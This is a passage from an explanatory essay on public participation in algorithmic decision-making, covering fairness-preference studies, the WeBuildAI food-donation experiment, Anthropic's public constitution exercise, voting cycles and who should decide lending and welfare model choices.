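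This is a good reply, but it applies equally to a judge's written guidelines or to Amsterdam's caseworkers. It gives people a reason to want a say in bail and welfare decisions, whether or not anyone uses AI. Maas and Moreno Inglés reply instead that people in modern societies can no longer opt out of AI. But people can't easily opt out of banks or electricity either, and legislatures usually regulate those without asking customers to help design them.

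The two sides disagree most about whether existing institutions are enough. Wong accepts indirect participation, so Himmelreich could answer that people already participate by electing the legislators who write discrimination law. Wong thinks these laws change too slowly and miss new kinds of discrimination that don't follow traits like race or sex. But gaps in the law don't show that every developer should consult the public. Himmelreich proposes making administrative and executive decisions more democratic, which an agency could do by following most of Wong's conditions.

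Unpaid consultation tends to leave out the people with the least time and money, who are often the ones an algorithm affects most. A city can pay them to take part. *The urban right to AI* recommends scaling the consultation effort to the risk, which would justify much more consultation about a welfare model than about software that schedules rubbish collection.

### Reasons everyone could accept

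Suppose a lender refuses a woman a loan and explains why, but she rejects the explanation. Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, asks whose standards should prevail. If the lender's standards prevail, accountability may become a formality, but if hers do, she could block even an accurate and ethical system.

Binns's answer is public reason, the idea that people who hold power over others must justify it by principles that all reasonable people could accept. A lender couldn't defend refusing a loan by appealing to religious beliefs. Complaints must meet the same standard, so if landlords used to favour tenants of one religion and a new scoring tool doesn't, those tenants can't demand their old advantage back.

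If the lender has to choose between equal error rates and equal selection rates, public reason can help exclude some bad arguments, but it doesn't settle the choice. Each option rests on a moral claim that reasonable people could accept as relevant, so someone still needs the authority to choose. Binns calls public reason only a partial answer.

### What people say they prefer

One way to choose would be to ask the public. Three experiments with American participants suggest that the answer depends on the question.

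| Study | What participants did | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) | Judged which of two algorithms was more discriminatory | Equal selection rates fitted most people's answers best |
| Saxena and colleagues (2019) | Judged ways to divide $50,000 between two loan applicants | People tended to favour dividing it in proportion to repayment rates |
| Harrison and colleagues (2020) | Compared two imperfect models for granting bail | People preferred equal false positive rates to equal accuracy |

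The lender couldn't follow all three, because approving people in proportion to the groups' base rates of 60% and 40% would make selection rates unequal. The studies don't strictly contradict one another, because they covered different decisions and offered different options. But they give a lender no reason to say that "the public" wants a particular measure.

Averages also hide disagreement. Harrison and colleagues had 502 participants, and for every trade-off they tested, a sizeable minority strongly preferred each side.

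People may answer differently after they have had time to learn about a question. In 2019 two British citizens' juries, which Lin discusses, each brought together 18 people for five days to consider whether AI should be accurate or explainable when it can't be both. The juries favoured accuracy in medicine, but in hiring and criminal justice they valued explanations at least as much. This is some evidence against a single rule for all uses of AI, though 36 people are too few to represent a country.

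### Letting people build the rule

*WeBuildAI* (2019), by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, describes an experiment that gave people more influence over how a Pittsburgh charity, 412 Food Rescue, chose which organisations should receive donated food. Sending food to the nearest one saved volunteers' time, but others might need it more.

Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff all helped build the rule. Each participant chose repeatedly between two possible recipients that differed in factors such as distance, poverty and how recently they had received food. A computer learned a model of that person's choices, and participants could also write a scoring rule. For each new donation, everyone's model ranked the possible recipients. The system combined the rankings with a Borda count, which gives a recipient more points the higher each model ranks it, and showed the top-ranked recipients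 to a staff member, who made the decision.

In a test on past donations, the system sent more food to poorer areas without making volunteers travel further on average. Participants generally thought the process was fair, and building the models exposed inconsistencies in how staff had been deciding.

The participants also decided how much each group's votes should count. On average they gave staff 46% of the weight, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. If each group voted as a bloc between two recipients, staff would win with the support of any one other group. Their large share may be reasonable, since they run the charity. The people who eat the food also have a stake, but they had a say only through the organisations that serve them.

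### Public input at AI companies

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic turned the statements with broad support into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. About half of its content overlapped with the company's own constitution. Anthropic then trained one model on each list. The two models performed about equally well in language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's list showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes.

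The voters fell into two groups with different opinions, and a statement needed support from both. One statement that failed was that AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities. Requiring agreement between the groups stops the larger one from imposing its views, but it leaves the disputed questions about fairness for someone at the company to settle.

Anthropic later took a principle about disability rights from this experiment and added it to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world on how its models should behave, compared their views with its own rules, and adopted only some of the changes the comparison suggested. In both cases the company decided what to do with the public's answers. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) calls Anthropic's experiment an initial step. A more critical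 forum post, *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short*, describes the usual processes as "superficial at best".

Carnegie Endowment (2026) concludes that the tools for large public deliberations already exist, but that democratic institutions lack the capacity and authority to use them well.

### When a majority prefers a harmful rule

Suppose a city has to choose between two versions of a welfare model. One wrongly flags 2% of group A and 30% of group B, while the other wrongly flags 4% of each. Group A makes up 90% of residents. If everyone votes for the version that is better for their own group, the first wins by 90% to 10%, although it wrongly flags more people overall (4.8% compared with 4%).

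A random panel may not help group B. If the city picks 20 residents by lot, there is a 12% chance that none of them belongs to B. The city could reserve seats for B, in line with Wielinga and Buijsman's demand for effective representation, but two members of a panel of 20 can still lose every vote. Giving each group a veto would protect B from new harms, but if the city already used the first version, it would also let A block a move away from it.

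Badano's test gives the right answer here, because people in B have a much stronger objection to a 30% risk than anyone has to a 4% risk. Applied strictly, though, the test would also favour a version that wrongly flagged 29% of everyone, about six times as many people overall. A safer approach is to let discrimination law rule out the worst options before anyone votes, and to require officials to explain any large harm to a minority.

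### When affected people disagree

The people an algorithm affects may not agree with one another. Suppose a hospital programme consults three equally large groups of patients about who should have priority, and they rank the options like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | The sickest | Those who would benefit most | Those who have waited longest |
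| Group 2 | Those who would benefit most | Those who have waited longest | The sickest |
| Group 3 | Those who have waited longest | The sickest | Those who would benefit most |

Two of the three groups would put the sickest patients ahead of those who would benefit most. Two would put those who would benefit most ahead of those who have waited longest, and two would put those who have waited longest ahead of the sickest. Whichever option the hospital picks, two of the groups would prefer another. If the hospital holds a vote between two of the options and then a second vote between the winner and the third, whoever sets the order can determine the result.

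Discussion may help, since people can change their minds or think of a compromise. If it doesn't, the hospital can't claim that it only did what patients wanted, so somebody has to decide and defend the choice.

### Consultation without the power to refuse

In 1969 the planner Sherry Arnstein described participation as a ladder. At the bottom, officials manipulate people into supporting a plan. In the middle, they consult people but can ignore them, and at the top, people share or control the decision. Amsterdam's Participation Council was in the middle, because it could influence the model but not stop it. Maas and Moreno Inglés say that real control would require being able to refuse a system altogether, which people who take part in AI design often can't do.

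Consultation can make a process seem fairer without changing the result. In another 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues, which Wielinga and Buijsman describe, groups used an algorithm to divide goods. Explaining how the algorithm worked didn't make people think it was fairer. Letting them discuss and change the result did make it seem fairer, even though 80% of the groups left the result as it was. Those groups may have checked the alternatives and found none better, which would be a good reason to trust the result. But a company could also offer people control in the hope that they won't use it. Lin warns of "democracy washing", where the word "democratic" discourages people from looking closely at what a company is doing.

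Being affected by a system shouldn't be enough to give someone a veto. Convicted drunk drivers, for example, shouldn't be able to block software that detects drunk driving. Welfare recipients have a stronger claim, because most of them have done nothing wrong and can't switch to another provider. But incorrect payments also cost taxpayers money. One solution is to let a body like the Participation Council force a public vote by elected representatives before a pilot begins.

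### Different decisions need different people

A rule for all lenders, one lender's choice of model and a decision to refuse one applicant a loan raise different questions, and no single body is well placed to answer them all.

| | General standard | One system | One decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | May lenders hold the effects of wage discrimination against applicants? | Which of its models should this lender use? | Should this lender have refused this woman? |
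| Who has the knowledge | Researchers, lenders and people who have faced discrimination | The developer, the lender and its applicants | The applicant and the lender's staff |
| Who has the right to decide | Elected legislators, within basic rights | The lender, within the law | The lender at first, then an independent reviewer |
| Who answers to whom | Legislators to voters | The lender to regulators and courts | The reviewer to an appeal court |

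Whoever sets a general standard should, above all, have the right to do so, because the standard will bind people who reject it. A citizens' jury could advise the legislature, and a standards body could specify how to measure the result.

Knowledge of the details matters more when the decision is about a single system. A private lender can reasonably choose between lawful models if it has to publish its reasons and let outsiders check its figures. A public agency needs more authority to make such a choice, because people can't choose a different welfare office. It should get approval from elected officials and give the people it may investigate a real chance to change or stop the plan.

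A woman who is refused a loan needs an independent reviewer who can correct her file and overturn the refusal. Wide participation would be a mistake in an individual case like hers. Her neighbours shouldn't vote on whether she gets the loan, and most of the relevant facts are private.

However, individual reviews can miss a difference in error rates between groups. If the lender wrongly refuses a larger share of the people who would repay in group B than in group A, each refusal may still look like an ordinary mistake. Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2024), in *Beyond Individual Accountability*, argues for democratic control of AI as well as individual accountability. At a minimum, reviewers should tell a regulator how often they overturn decisions in each group, and the regulator should be able to order the lender to change its model.
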